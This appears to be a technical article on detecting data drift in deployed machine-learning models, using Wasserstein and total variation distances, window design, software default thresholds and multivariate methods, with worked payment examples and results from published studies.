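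Dedecker and Merlevède, in *Behavior of the Wasserstein distance between the empirical and the marginal distributions*, analyse the general case for a single window and the true distribution. If the dependence between distant observations fades quickly enough, the noise still shrinks as 1/√n, but its size depends on the covariances between observations at every time lag, and positive covariances increase it. If the dependence fades too slowly, the noise shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, so a larger window reduces it less than the formula suggests.

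One remedy is to shuffle blocks, such as whole days, instead of single payments. This keeps the correlation within each day but leaves far fewer possible divisions. Two windows of seven days each allow 3,432 divisions, which is plenty. Comparing one day with the previous seven allows only eight, so the p-value cannot be below 1/8. In that case the company has to use a threshold from past windows, which already contain the correlation.

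### Default thresholds in monitoring software

Default drift rules differ between monitoring tools. MLRun (2024), an open-source platform for running machine-learning models, averages TV and the Hellinger distance. DataEval, a library for evaluating datasets, divides the W1 between training and operational data by the W1 between training and validation data. NannyML defaults to the Jensen-Shannon distance and offers W1 as an option but not TV (Nuyttens, *Source code for nannyml.drift.univariate.calculator*).

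| Software | Distance | Default rule for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Evidently AI | Normed W1, for numeric features with more than 1,000 reference records | At least 0.1 |
| Evidently AI | TV, for categorical features if the user selects it | p-value below 0.05 |
| MLRun | Mean of TV and Hellinger, averaged over all features | 0.5 for possible drift, 0.7 for detected drift |
| DataEval | Ratio of the two W1 distances, for each feature | Above 1.4 for any feature |
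| NannyML | W1, if the user selects it | Mean plus three standard deviations of the reference chunks' distances |

By default, Evidently AI's library uses either a statistical test or a distance with a fixed threshold, depending only on the size of the reference set. If a company has 5,000 reference payments and 100 current ones, the normed W1 for a normally distributed feature averages 0.13 without any drift. This is above the threshold of 0.1, so the monitor would raise a false alarm more often than not. The current window needs about 170 payments for this average to fall below the threshold, and about 770 for it to fall to half the threshold. With 1,000 reference payments or fewer, the library would use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test instead, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

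For TV, the same library returns a p-value, so a low number indicates drift. Evidently AI's *evidently.calculations.stattests*, an older reference page, lists a permutation test with 100 shuffles by default, but describes the output for TV as a distance. An operator should check which one a given version returns, because 0.03 would indicate little drift if it is a distance but statistically significant drift if it is a p-value.

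DataEval sensibly measures its baseline noise floor directly from data, but the documentation describes no adjustment for the number of records. Suppose there are 10,000 training records, 1,000 validation records and 200 operational records. By the formula, the expected W1 without drift is 2.15 times as large for the operational data as for the validation data, well above the limit of 1.4. The operator can avoid this problem by using a validation set of the same size as the operational batches. Even then, the baseline is a single measurement that may be low by chance, and with many features some baselines almost certainly will be.

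MLRun's thresholds are far higher than the noise floor in most cases, so its weakness is that it misses drift. If every feature is normal and shifts by the same number of standard deviations, the average reaches 0.5 at a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations and 0.7 at about 2.2. The threshold in Evidently AI corresponds to a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. Averaging over features also hides drift in any one of them. If one feature out of ten changes so much that its values in the two windows no longer overlap, it adds only 0.1 to the average, and MLRun would report no drift.

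## Choosing which windows to compare

An operator can compare each window with the one just before it or with a fixed reference, such as the training data. The same drift can look very different in the two designs. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) use both in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. They compare neighbouring windows on public test data, and use a fixed reference for a table of 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, partly because that design takes much less computing.

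### Sudden and slow changes

The table shows the normed W1 for two kinds of drift, ignoring sampling noise. In one, the average payment jumps by 0.5 standard deviations at the start of day 10. In the other, it rises by 0.02 standard deviations every day. Each window is one day, and the fixed reference is day 0.

| Day | Jump, against the previous day | Jump, against day 0 | Slow rise, against the previous day | Slow rise, against day 0 |
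|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.1, comparing successive days raises one alarm for the jump, on day 10, and an operator who misses it gets no reminder. The distance from the fixed reference stays at 0.5 for as long as payments remain at the new level. Comparing successive days never raises an alarm for the slow rise, although by day 50 the average payment is one standard deviation above where it started. The distance from the fixed reference reaches the threshold on day 5. TV follows the same pattern, at 0.008 between successive days and 0.38 between day 0 and day 50.

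Lowering the threshold for successive days to 0.02 would cause many false alarms, because even with 10,000 payments a day the noise floor is 0.018. Longer windows work better. If the average rises steadily by 0.02 a day, the payments in one week are on average seven days newer than those in the week before, so W1 between successive weeks is 7 × 0.02 = 0.14, which is above the original threshold.

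The two designs are also useful together. A high reading in both indicates a recent sudden change. If only the fixed comparison gives a high reading, the data changed some time ago or have been changing slowly. If only the successive comparison does, the data have probably returned to normal, for example because a sale has ended.

To use a fixed reference, one must decide which data it contains. Hinder, Artelt and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Change Point Detection using Spectral Drift Detection*, point out that a method that collects a new reference after each alarm may be unable to detect another change until it has enough data. For a model that nobody has retrained, the training data are the natural choice, since comparing against them measures how far current payments are from those the model learned from. Another option is a growing reference, which includes all data since a fixed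 date. This reduces noise but makes slow drift look smaller. In the slow-rise example, the average of the first 50 days has risen by about half a standard deviation, so the reading on day 50 is about 0.5 instead of 1.

Successive readings are dependent in both designs. An unusual Tuesday affects the comparisons with both Monday and Wednesday, and an unusual reference day affects every later reading. Pullu and colleagues therefore report how often and how quickly each method detected a change, rather than relying on its nominal false-alarm rate.

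### Total shift and path length

The triangle inequality limits the distance between the first and last windows to the sum of the distances between successive windows, but that sum can be large even when each distance is small. If W1 is just under 0.1 standard deviations in each of fifty daily readings, the total shift could be almost 5 standard deviations. TV could reach its maximum of 1 after just over ten daily readings of just under 0.1.

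In 2015, Webb and colleagues defined four quantities that separate how far a distribution has moved from how it got there. They apply to any distance D between the distributions at two times, t and u:

- Magnitude is D(t,u), the distance between the start and the end.
- Duration is u − t.
- Path length is the sum of the distances between successive moments from t to u, as the steps become ever shorter.
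- Rate is the distance per unit of time over a very short interval. The average rate is the path length divided by the duration.

If the average payment rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day for 50 days, the W1 magnitude and path length are both 1 standard deviation. If it rises for 25 days and then falls back at the same speed, the path length is still 1 and the average rate is still 0.02 a day, but the magnitude is 0. Comparing each window with a fixed reference measures the magnitude, while comparing successive windows estimates the rate.

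According to Webb and colleagues, path length equals magnitude when drift always goes in one direction. This holds for W1 if every quantile moves the same way, but often fails for TV. When a normal distribution moves up by 5 standard deviations, the TV between start and end is 0.99, but the TV path length is about 2.0.

Path length is also hard to estimate from samples, because every step adds noise. With 1,000 payments a day, the noise floor of 0.058 adds up over 50 days to 2.9 standard deviations of apparent movement.

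### How long an alarm takes

After a sudden change, the current window contains a mixture of old and new data. Let P be the old distribution, Q the new one, and a the share of the window that comes after the change. The window's distribution is then (1 − a)P + aQ. For any event A, its probability differs from the old one by:

(1 − a)P(A) + aQ(A) − P(A) = a(Q(A) − P(A))

Every difference in probability is therefore a times its full size, and so is the largest one, which is TV. The same holds for the gap between the cumulative functions at each amount, so the area between them, W1, is also a times its full value. Ignoring noise, an alarm needs this many new records:

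records until the alarm = window length × threshold / full distance

With a window of 1,000 records, an alarm threshold of 0.1 and a distance of 0.5 once the window contains only new data, the alarm is triggered after 200 new records. If the distance for a full window of new data is below the threshold, the alarm is never triggered.

The formula applies when the operator recalculates the distance after every record. If the operator instead waits for a full window of 1,000 new records, the delay depends on where in the window the change falls. If the change comes just under 200 records before the end of a window, the distance for that window stays below 0.1. The next reading comes 1,000 records later, so the delay is almost 1,200 records.

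When two neighbouring windows both slide forward, the delay is the same, but the alarm doesn't last. The distance reaches 0.5 at 1,000 records after the change, when the current window holds only new data. It then falls as new data enter the reference window, and returns to zero at 2,000 records. It is above 0.1 only between 200 and 1,800 records. Hinder, Artelt and their co-authors prove that the maximum mean discrepancy rises and falls in the same way.

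A shorter window reduces the delay but is noisier, so it needs a higher threshold. In the next table, the threshold is twice the noise floor of the normed W1 for a normally distributed feature and two windows of equal size.

| Records per window | Threshold | Delay if the full distance is 0.5 | Delay if the full distance is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 70 | No alarm |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 230 | No alarm |
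| 10,000 | 0.036 | 730 | 3,600 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 2,300 | 11,500 |

A window 100 times as long increases the delay for a large change only tenfold, because the threshold falls as the window grows. It can also detect changes a tenth the size. But a long window may miss a change that soon reverses. With 1,000 records and a threshold of 0.1, a shift with a full distance of 0.5 that lasts 150 records never raises the measured distance above 0.075. This explains the rule in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* that large windows can miss rapid drift and small ones can miss gradual drift.

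Some researchers choose the window length by experiment. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) tested windows of 5 to 100 time steps on simulated crowd data, using the mean, the variance and a statistic based on the Wasserstein distance. It used 50 as a compromise between a short delay and stable readings. That number depends on the data and is of little use as a guide for payments, but a company could run a similar experiment by inserting artificial shifts into its own past data.

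### Several window sizes at once

The algorithm of Kifer and colleagues avoids having to choose a single length. For one pair of windows, it works as follows:

1. Fill a baseline window with the first records, and a current window with the records that follow.
2. When a new record arrives, slide the current window forward by one record and leave the baseline where it is.
3. Compute the distance between the two windows.
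4. If it exceeds the threshold, report a change, empty both windows and start again with the data that follow.

Several pairs of windows run in parallel, each with its own lengths and threshold, and an alarm from any pair restarts them all. Small windows can catch large, sudden changes, while large windows can catch smaller changes that last longer. Kifer and colleagues say it is crucial to keep the baseline fixed so that the algorithm always has a record of the original distribution.

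Because the algorithm checks after every record, an ordinary 5% threshold would soon produce a false alarm. Kifer and colleagues limit the chance of any false alarm within a set number of records, for example to 5% in 50,000. They simulate many streams without drift, note the largest distance in each, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima. For the statistics they use, such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov, one simulation works for all continuous data, because only the order of the values matters. W1 depends on the values themselves, so a company would have to simulate streams from its own stable payments.

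In their experiments, each stream had two million values, and its distribution changed every 20,000 values, so it changed 99 times. They used four pairs of windows, with 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 values per window. In one test, the data came from a normal distribution with an initial mean of 50 and standard deviation of 5, and each parameter shifted by a random amount of up to 0.6 at every change. With the stricter threshold, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic gave only 9 alarms on time and 27 that were late or false. Shifts this small are hard to detect, since 0.6 is only 0.12 of the initial standard deviation. They did not test W1, but its noise floor would be 0.045 standard deviations even in the largest windows.

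Restarting the comparison after an alarm makes sense if the company also retrains its model. If it keeps the old model, later readings measure only the change since the last alarm, and several moderate shifts could move the data far from the training set. In that case, it is safer to also compare every new window with the training data.

### Adaptive windows

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, an algorithm that sets the window's length from the data. ADWIN keeps one window of recent values, which grows while the data are stable. It splits this window in many ways into an older and a newer part, and compares the averages of the two parts. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain for parts of those sizes, ADWIN drops the oldest data and checks again. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on its rates of false alarms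 and missed changes.

Suppose the window holds 10,000 payments and a change with a TV distance of 0.4 happened 1,000 payments ago. If an operator splits the window in half, only a fifth of the newer half comes after the change, so the distance is 0.08. Splitting at the change gives the full 0.4, but the estimate is noisier because the newer part has only 1,000 payments. Trying many splits also means running many tests, so each one needs a stricter threshold.

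A poor split can hide a change completely. If customers switch to wallets for the middle two days of a four-day window and then switch back, each half contains one normal day and one unusual day, and the distance between the halves is zero. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues warn that averaging over a window can make drift undetectable in this way, but they also cite theoretical work suggesting that this is not a problem in practice.

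ADWIN compares averages, not whole distributions. For a yes-or-no value, such as whether a payment came from a wallet, the difference in averages equals TV. For amounts, ADWIN misses any change that leaves the average the same, however large W1 is. An operator could compute W1 at each split instead, but Bifet and Gavaldà's guarantees would not automatically apply.

### Weekly cycles and a new electricity market

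Neighbouring windows may differ for predictable reasons. Webb and colleagues (2017) used TV to measure drift in a dataset of airline flights, whose inputs include the airline, the airports and the time of day. They left out the day of the week; including it would have made the TV between any two successive days equal to 1.

In the first two weeks, the daily readings followed a weekly cycle. The inputs changed a lot from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, less from Sunday to Monday, and very little between working days. Webb and colleagues also compared the seven days before each date with the seven days starting on that date. Each window contains every day of the week once, so the cycle disappeared, and there was little drift between the first two weeks.

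The cycle then broke down, and the drift from week to week rose sharply. Webb and colleagues do not know the dates of the flights, but suggest weather or public holidays as possible causes. Of the inputs, the time of day contributed most to the daily drift for most of the period, while the airports and flight lengths changed most from week to week.

Windows that cover whole weeks remove the effect of a weekly cycle. A ten-day window contains two weekend days if it starts on a Monday but four if it starts on a Friday, so the share of weekend days can differ by 20 percentage points between windows. If the TV distance between weekday and weekend payments is 0.5, this difference alone produces a TV distance of 0.10 between the windows. Alternatively, the company can compare each Saturday with earlier Saturdays, which keeps the short delay of a daily check.

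*A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification* (2025) found a similar problem in simulated data whose mean rose and fell periodically. The Wasserstein distance and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised very many alarms, while the population stability index raised few. The distribution does change, so the alarms are not strictly false, but an operator who expects the cycle has no use for them.

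Webb and colleagues' other example is a half-hourly record of electricity prices and demand in the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria from May 1996 to December 1998. For each day, they computed the TV between the previous 30 days and the following 30. Drift in the inputs rose suddenly on 2 May 1997, when a trial of a national electricity market began. Until then, the recorded price and demand in Victoria and the power transferred between the states had been constant. Drift in the New South Wales figures stayed about the same.

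An annotated chart in their later paper shows that the Victorian price briefly dominated the drift, after which the prices in both states contributed. The market had changed permanently, but comparing neighbouring months becomes less sensitive to the change once both months come after it. A comparison with a fixed reference from 1996 would have continued to show a large TV for the Victorian price whenever it differed from its old constant value.

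This design suits historical analysis better than live monitoring. The reading for 2 May needs data up to the end of the month, so an operator could not have computed it until 1 June.

### The window dilemma

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that the drift an operator perceives is a product of the chosen windows and does not necessarily reflect the process behind the data. In its example, a normal distribution keeps a standard deviation of 1 while its mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. To compare the start with the end, an operator has to split the data. An early split represents the initial distribution accurately but the final one poorly, a late split does the opposite, and a split in the middle represents neither accurately.

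If the mean rises steadily, however, the W1 between the two parts is the same for every split. Moving the split later raises the average of both parts equally, so the difference between them stays at 5, half the true distance of 10 between start and end. TV varies only from about 0.78 to 0.84, compared with almost 1 between start and end. Both distances therefore understate the total change. The choice of split matters much more after a sudden change, as the ADWIN example showed.

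Gower-Winter and colleagues also call drift detection ill-posed, because operators rarely know when real data changed and so cannot check whether an alarm was correct. A partial remedy is to test each suspected change again. *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second stage that discards statistically insignificant changes and identifies which variables changed. The first stage can then be a fast detector with short windows. But the second stage can only show that the data before and after the suspected change differ, not that the difference affects the model.

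Gower-Winter and colleagues tested whether detectors are useful by comparing 22 prediction methods on 11 real or partly real data streams. Two simple models, naive Bayes and a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that learns from one record at a time), restarted training whenever a detector raised an alarm. DDM and ADWIN monitored the models' errors, while D3 and IBDD monitored the inputs. None of the detectors used TV or W1. The table gives each combination's median rank for accuracy, where 1 is best.

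| When the model restarts | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 13 |
| On a fixed schedule | 12 | 13 |
| After a DDM alarm | 14 | 9 |
| After an ADWIN alarm | 16 | 12 |
| After a D3 alarm (logistic regression) | 15 | 10 |
| After a D3 alarm (Hoeffding tree) | 9 | 9 |
| After an IBDD alarm | 10 | 11 |

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did better than all of these even without a drift detector. A forest that periodically retrained on all past data had a median rank of 3, and one that used only recent data ranked 4. The best method, with a rank of 2, was a forest with built-in drift detection, but it lost much of its advantage when it could learn only as often as the others.

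Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of model often matters more than whether it responds to drift. Their results support this, but all five detectors still ranked above the fixed schedule with the Hoeffding tree, and two did with naive Bayes. In the experiment, the model received the correct label after every prediction. A payment company waits weeks for many of its labels, so it could not retrain on such recent data.

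The best window for retraining may differ from the best one for detecting drift. Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, trained models on the latest 20, 50 or 500 records of artificial streams. With fast drift, naive Bayes made the fewest errors with 20 records, while two models of greater complexity needed longer windows because they had more probabilities to estimate. At a medium rate of drift, 50 records worked best.

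## Many features, images and embeddings

A monitor that compares each feature separately cannot detect a change in how the features vary together. Suppose two features are coin flips. In the reference window the coins always agree, and in the current window they are independent.

| First coin, second coin | Reference | Current | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
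| Heads, tails | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tails, tails | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each coin shows heads half the time in both windows, so the TV for either coin alone is 0. The TV between the joint distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or 0.50. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, W1 is also 0 for each coin and 0.50 for the pair, because half the mass has to move one unit.

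Payments can change in the same way. If all large payments used to be bank transfers and all small ones wallet payments, and customers now use both types for both sizes, the totals for each type and each size can stay the same. A fraud model trained only on the old payments would then receive many small transfers and large wallet payments, which were absent from its training data.

Webb and colleagues found that the vegetation and water indices in the satellite images of French farmland each drifted relatively little between May and November, but each showed high drift when combined with most of the other inputs. Part of that increase is automatic, because a pair of features always drifts at least as much as either feature alone.

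### Total variation with many features

To see why, let X be the features already in use and Z the ones added, and let p and q be the joint probabilities in the two windows. The probability of x alone is the sum of p(x,z) over all z, so:

TV(X) = ½ Σ_x |Σ_z (p(x,z) − q(x,z))| ≤ ½ Σ_x Σ_z |p(x,z) − q(x,z)| = TV(X,Z)

Webb and colleagues prove the inequality using the fact that the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. It also follows from the definition of TV as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Every event about X is also an event about X and Z together, so adding features cannot lower this maximum.

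Adding a stable feature that is unrelated to the others leaves TV unchanged. But in real data most features drift a little, and Webb and colleagues warn that many small differences can bring TV close to 1. The next table shows the true TV when every feature is normally distributed, independent of the others, and shifts by 0.1 standard deviations.

| Number of features | Joint TV |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
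| 10 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 |

With 10,000 features, TV can no longer distinguish this slight shift from a complete replacement of the data.

Sampling noise makes the problem worse, because d yes-or-no features have 2^d combinations. If all combinations are equally likely and each window holds 1,000 payments, the noise floor is 0.02 for one feature, 0.10 for five, 0.53 for ten and above 0.99 for twenty. Twenty features have about a million combinations, so hardly any combination occurs in both windows.

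### Wasserstein distance with many features

W1 has no fixed maximum, unlike TV, but with many features its noise floor falls very slowly as the window grows. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that if extreme values are rare enough, the average W1 between a window of n observations and the true distribution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) for one feature, n^(−1/2) · log n for two, and n^(−1/d) for d features when d is three or more. At these rates, halving the noise takes about four times as much data with one feature, eight times with three, and 1,024 times with ten.

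Fournier and Guillin also show that this rate cannot be improved in general. If n payments are drawn at random from an even distribution over a cube with d dimensions, one per feature, and the cube is divided into n equal small cubes, about 37% of the small cubes will contain no payment. Most of the mass in those empty cubes has to travel a distance comparable to a small cube's side. The side is proportional to n^(−1/d), which shrinks very slowly as n grows when d is large.

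*Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives explicit upper limits. The table applies them to 10,000 payments in a cube with sides of length 1, where the distance between two points is their largest difference in any one feature. The middle column gives a lower limit for evenly spread data. With n payments and d features, this limit holds however well the payments cover the cube, because the points within a distance r of some payment fill at most n · (2r)^d of the cube, and the remaining mass must travel farther than r.

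| Number of features | Lower limit on W1 | Fournier's upper limit on the average W1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 1.81 |

For 100 features the upper limit is useless, since no two points in the cube are more than 1 apart. The lower limit on W1 is 0.45 even without drift, and a million payments would reduce it only to 0.43. These figures are for the distance between one window and the true distribution. The average distance between two windows is at least as large.

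Real data often cause less trouble than evenly spread data. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove that the convergence rate depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which can be much lower than the number of features. If a table lists each amount in euros, in dollars and as the tax due at a fixed rate, it has three features but only one intrinsic dimension. They also show that the noise can fall quickly in small samples and more slowly in large ones. This can happen when the data form tight clusters, which look like single points until the sample is large enough to show their shape.

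A permutation test can still work when the noise floor is high. Weed and Bach prove that W1 stays close to its average, so a real shift can stand out from the shuffled distances. But the measured distance is then a poor guide to the size of the drift.

Computing time is a separate obstacle. Exact transport takes on the order of n³ log n steps, so ten times as many payments take more than a thousand times as long, and a permutation test repeats the calculation for every shuffle. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* describes the Wasserstein distance as scaling well to many features but impractical for large volumes of data. This is fair for computing time, because extra features only make each pairwise distance a little slower to calculate, but it is not true of sampling noise.

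### Sliced Wasserstein distance

The sliced Wasserstein distance replaces one difficult problem with many easy ones:

1. Standardise the features, so that units such as euros and days do not decide the result.
2. Draw a random direction, which is a list of d weights whose squares add up to 1.
3. Turn each payment into a single number, the weighted sum of its features. This projects the payment onto a line.
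4. Sort the projected values in each window and compute the ordinary one-dimensional W1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for perhaps 100 directions and average the results.

In the coin example, projecting onto a line that keeps only the first coin gives a distance of 0. Projecting onto a diagonal line, which adds the coins with equal weights, gives 0.35. The sliced distance is the average over all directions, 0.19, so it detects the change that comparing each coin separately misses. It is smaller than the joint W1 of 0.50 because projecting points onto a line never increases the distance between them.

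In their comparison of drift measures, Hinder and colleagues prove that, for data within a bounded range, a random direction distinguishes any two different distributions with probability 1. The original features do not have this guarantee, as in the coin example, and neither do the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most.

Each line in the sliced distance has only the noise of a one-dimensional distance, however many features there are, but averaging over lines dilutes a shift in a single feature. If one of 100 standardised features shifts by one standard deviation, the average shift along a random line is only 0.08, not much above the noise floor of 0.058 for windows of 1,000 payments. Comparing that feature separately would give a distance of about 1. It therefore makes sense to use the sliced distance alongside the separate distances.

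Pullu and colleagues tested the sliced distance with 100 directions on the table from the retailer Trendyol. They injected artificial drift into 11 columns, including an outcome they had constructed, and checked whether larger drift gave larger readings. They also tested the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar records are within each window with how similar they are between the two windows. To make MMD fast enough, they approximated it with 200 random features.

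For the stronger injections, the sliced distance had a correlation of 0.82 with the size of the drift and a false-alarm rate of about 10%. MMD had a correlation of 0.94 and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The false-alarm rates are not a fair comparison of the two distances, because MMD's threshold was calibrated on data without drift, while the sliced distance's was fixed at 0.05. Neither measure was reliable for the weaker injections, which is unsurprising because they changed at most 0.57% of the rows and so changed TV by at most 0.0057.

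Each reading took between 2.7 and 5.6 seconds on a cluster of up to 256 processors. A separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each column was useless because it raised an alarm for every window, with or without drift. Columns resembling identification numbers caused this, since they differed between the samples regardless of the injected drift. An operator should remove such columns before computing any distance.

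### Entropic approximation

Another way to save time is to solve the full transport problem approximately. The entropic method rewards plans that spread mass over many destinations, which makes the best plan much easier to find. A parameter ε, in the same units as the distances, sets the strength of the reward. The calculation, known as Sinkhorn's algorithm, has these steps:

1. Compute the distance c between every reference payment and every current payment.
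2. Give each pair the starting weight exp(−c/ε), so that close pairs get much more weight than distant ones.
3. Rescale the weights of each reference payment so that they add up to its mass, 1/n.
4. Rescale the weights of each current payment in the same way. This slightly upsets the totals from step 3.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until both sets of totals are almost exactly right.
6. Multiply each weight by its distance and add up the results.

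Each round takes on the order of n² steps, or 100 million for two windows of 10,000 payments. The usual form of the method still needs a table of all pairwise distances.

Entropic regularisation blurs the transport plan. Suppose both windows hold one payment of €0 and one of €10, so the exact W1 is 0. With ε = €10, the entropic plan sends 27% of the mass to the wrong payment and gives a distance of €2.69. With ε = €1, the distance is less than a tenth of a cent, but a smaller ε generally needs more rounds. A common correction compares each window with itself and subtracts the average of the two resulting distances. A large ε also reduces sampling noise by averaging over many neighbouring payments, but this averaging blurs real differences too.

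### Bins from a tree

A grid divides every feature into bins, so each new feature multiplies the number of cells. A tree avoids this by splitting the data on one feature at a time, for instance into amounts above and below €50, and then splitting each part again. The final parts, called leaves, serve as the bins for TV, and the operator chooses how many to use. With 32 equally likely leaves and 1,000 payments per window, the noise floor is 0.10 whether the data have five features or 500.

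The result depends on where the splits fall. In the coin example, a tree has to split on both coins to find the TV of 0.50. After one split, each leaf holds half of each window and the TV is 0. Hinder and colleagues compare several ways to choose the splits. Random trees choose the feature and the split point at random, while kdq-trees go through the features in turn and divide each range in the middle. Moment trees, which Hinder and colleagues propose for drift detection, are trained to predict when each record arrived, so they tend to split the data where the windows differ.

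A tree fitted to the two windows will also reflect chance differences between them, so a permutation test has to build a new tree for every shuffle.

### A classifier trained to tell the windows apart

An operator can use a classifier to compare the two windows on all the features at once, without bins. As described earlier, the operator trains it to tell the windows apart, then estimates TV as twice its accuracy on held-out records, minus 1.

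For the coins, the best rule is to guess "reference" when they agree and "current" when they differ. This rule is right 75% of the time, which gives the correct TV of 0.50. Hinder and colleagues show that if a family of classifiers is flexible enough to represent any pattern, the error of its best member determines TV exactly. Logistic regression is less flexible because it bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the features. Its best weights are zero whenever every feature has the same mean in both windows, as the coins do, so it could not distinguish the two windows.

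A random forest can find such patterns. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) trains one to distinguish successive windows of malware samples. It also averages W1 across features, but this average would miss a change like the one in the coins.

The malware study evaluates its forest by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random current record a higher score than a random reference record. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the windows. AUC does not convert directly into TV, because even for the best possible classifier, an AUC of 0.75 is compatible with any TV from 0.29 to 0.50. Accuracy is the better measure for an operator who wants to know TV.

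### A comparison on seven datasets

Hinder and colleagues tested these ways of summarising data on four artificial datasets and three real ones, which covered electricity prices, forest cover and Nebraska weather. They added each record's label to its features, so a change in P(Y given X) became a change in the joint distribution. In the main results, each trial used 150 records, 75 from before the drift and 75 from after it. Each trial had a counterpart without drift, which contained the same records in shuffled order. They ran every experiment 1,000 times.

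The table shows how often the reading with drift was higher than the reading without it. A method that could not detect the drift would score about 0.50. The nearest-neighbour column uses the local drift degree, the MMD column uses the MMD distance, and the other columns use TV.

| Dataset | Moment trees (forest) | Random lines | Separate features | Random trees | MMD | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
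| SEA (artificial) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Rotating hyperplane (artificial) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Stagger (artificial) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RandomRBF (artificial) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Electricity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forest cover | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Weather | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

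In the rotating-hyperplane data, the label shows which side of a boundary a point lies on, and the drift rotates the boundary. As with the coins, the features and the label can each keep the same distribution while the relation between them changes. Bins on separate features did no better than chance on these data, and neither did MMD. With a suitable measure of similarity and enough data, MMD can detect any difference between joint distributions, but a joint measure can still fail with 75 records per window.

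Across all the settings tested, the method of summarising the data had the largest effect on the results, followed by the dataset. Window length and split position had a moderate effect. The choice of distance made hardly any difference, but the Wasserstein distance was not among those compared.

When Hinder and colleagues added features of pure noise to the electricity data, only moment trees could still detect the drift. Moment trees also located changes more accurately. In the weather data, the reading at the true moment of change was higher than the reading 18 records later in 93% of trials, compared with 60% for separate features.

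Detecting drift in practice is probably harder than the table suggests. For the real datasets, Hinder and colleagues used only pairs of windows that a statistical test had already found to be different. They also chose each method's settings according to how well it had separated drift from no drift in an earlier run.

### Counting the records that fit no known pattern

A monitor can track the probability of a single event instead of measuring the whole joint distribution. Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, models normal data as a set of Gaussian clusters and measures the share of a window that lies too far from every cluster. The difference in this share between two windows cannot exceed the TV between them, because falling outside every cluster is one of the events over which TV takes its maximum.

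The usual limit of three standard deviations fails when there are many features. With d features, a record's squared distance from its cluster's centre, measured in standard deviations, is the sum of d squared deviations that average 1 each. A typical record is therefore about √d from the centre, which is 8 with 64 features, so almost every normal record is outside the limit. Asadi instead sets the limit so that only 1% of normal records should exceed it, which gives 4.1 standard deviations for six features and 9.7 for 64.

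Asadi tested the method on seven datasets with 3 to 64 features, from fields such as network security and medical imaging. The windows held up to 500 records, and the drifted ones contained a fixed share of known anomalies. The AUC here is the probability that a drifted window gets a higher reading than a clean one. With 10% anomalies, the new limit raised the AUC from 0.50 to 1.00 on a dataset with 36 features, and from 0.50 to 0.89 on one with 64.

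| Measure | 10% anomalies, lowest AUC on any dataset | 2% anomalies, average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained mass, new limit | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Sliced Wasserstein, 128 lines | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Classifier (logistic regression) | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| MMD | 0.93 | 0.60 |

A window of 500 records with 2% anomalies contains ten of them, and its TV from a clean distribution is at most 0.02. Ten records have little effect on an average over the whole window, but they stand out in a count that would normally be about five. The comparison favours the unexplained mass in one respect, because Asadi fitted the clusters to the full training set but gave the other three methods only 500 reference records. The classifier might also have done better with a more flexible model than logistic regression.

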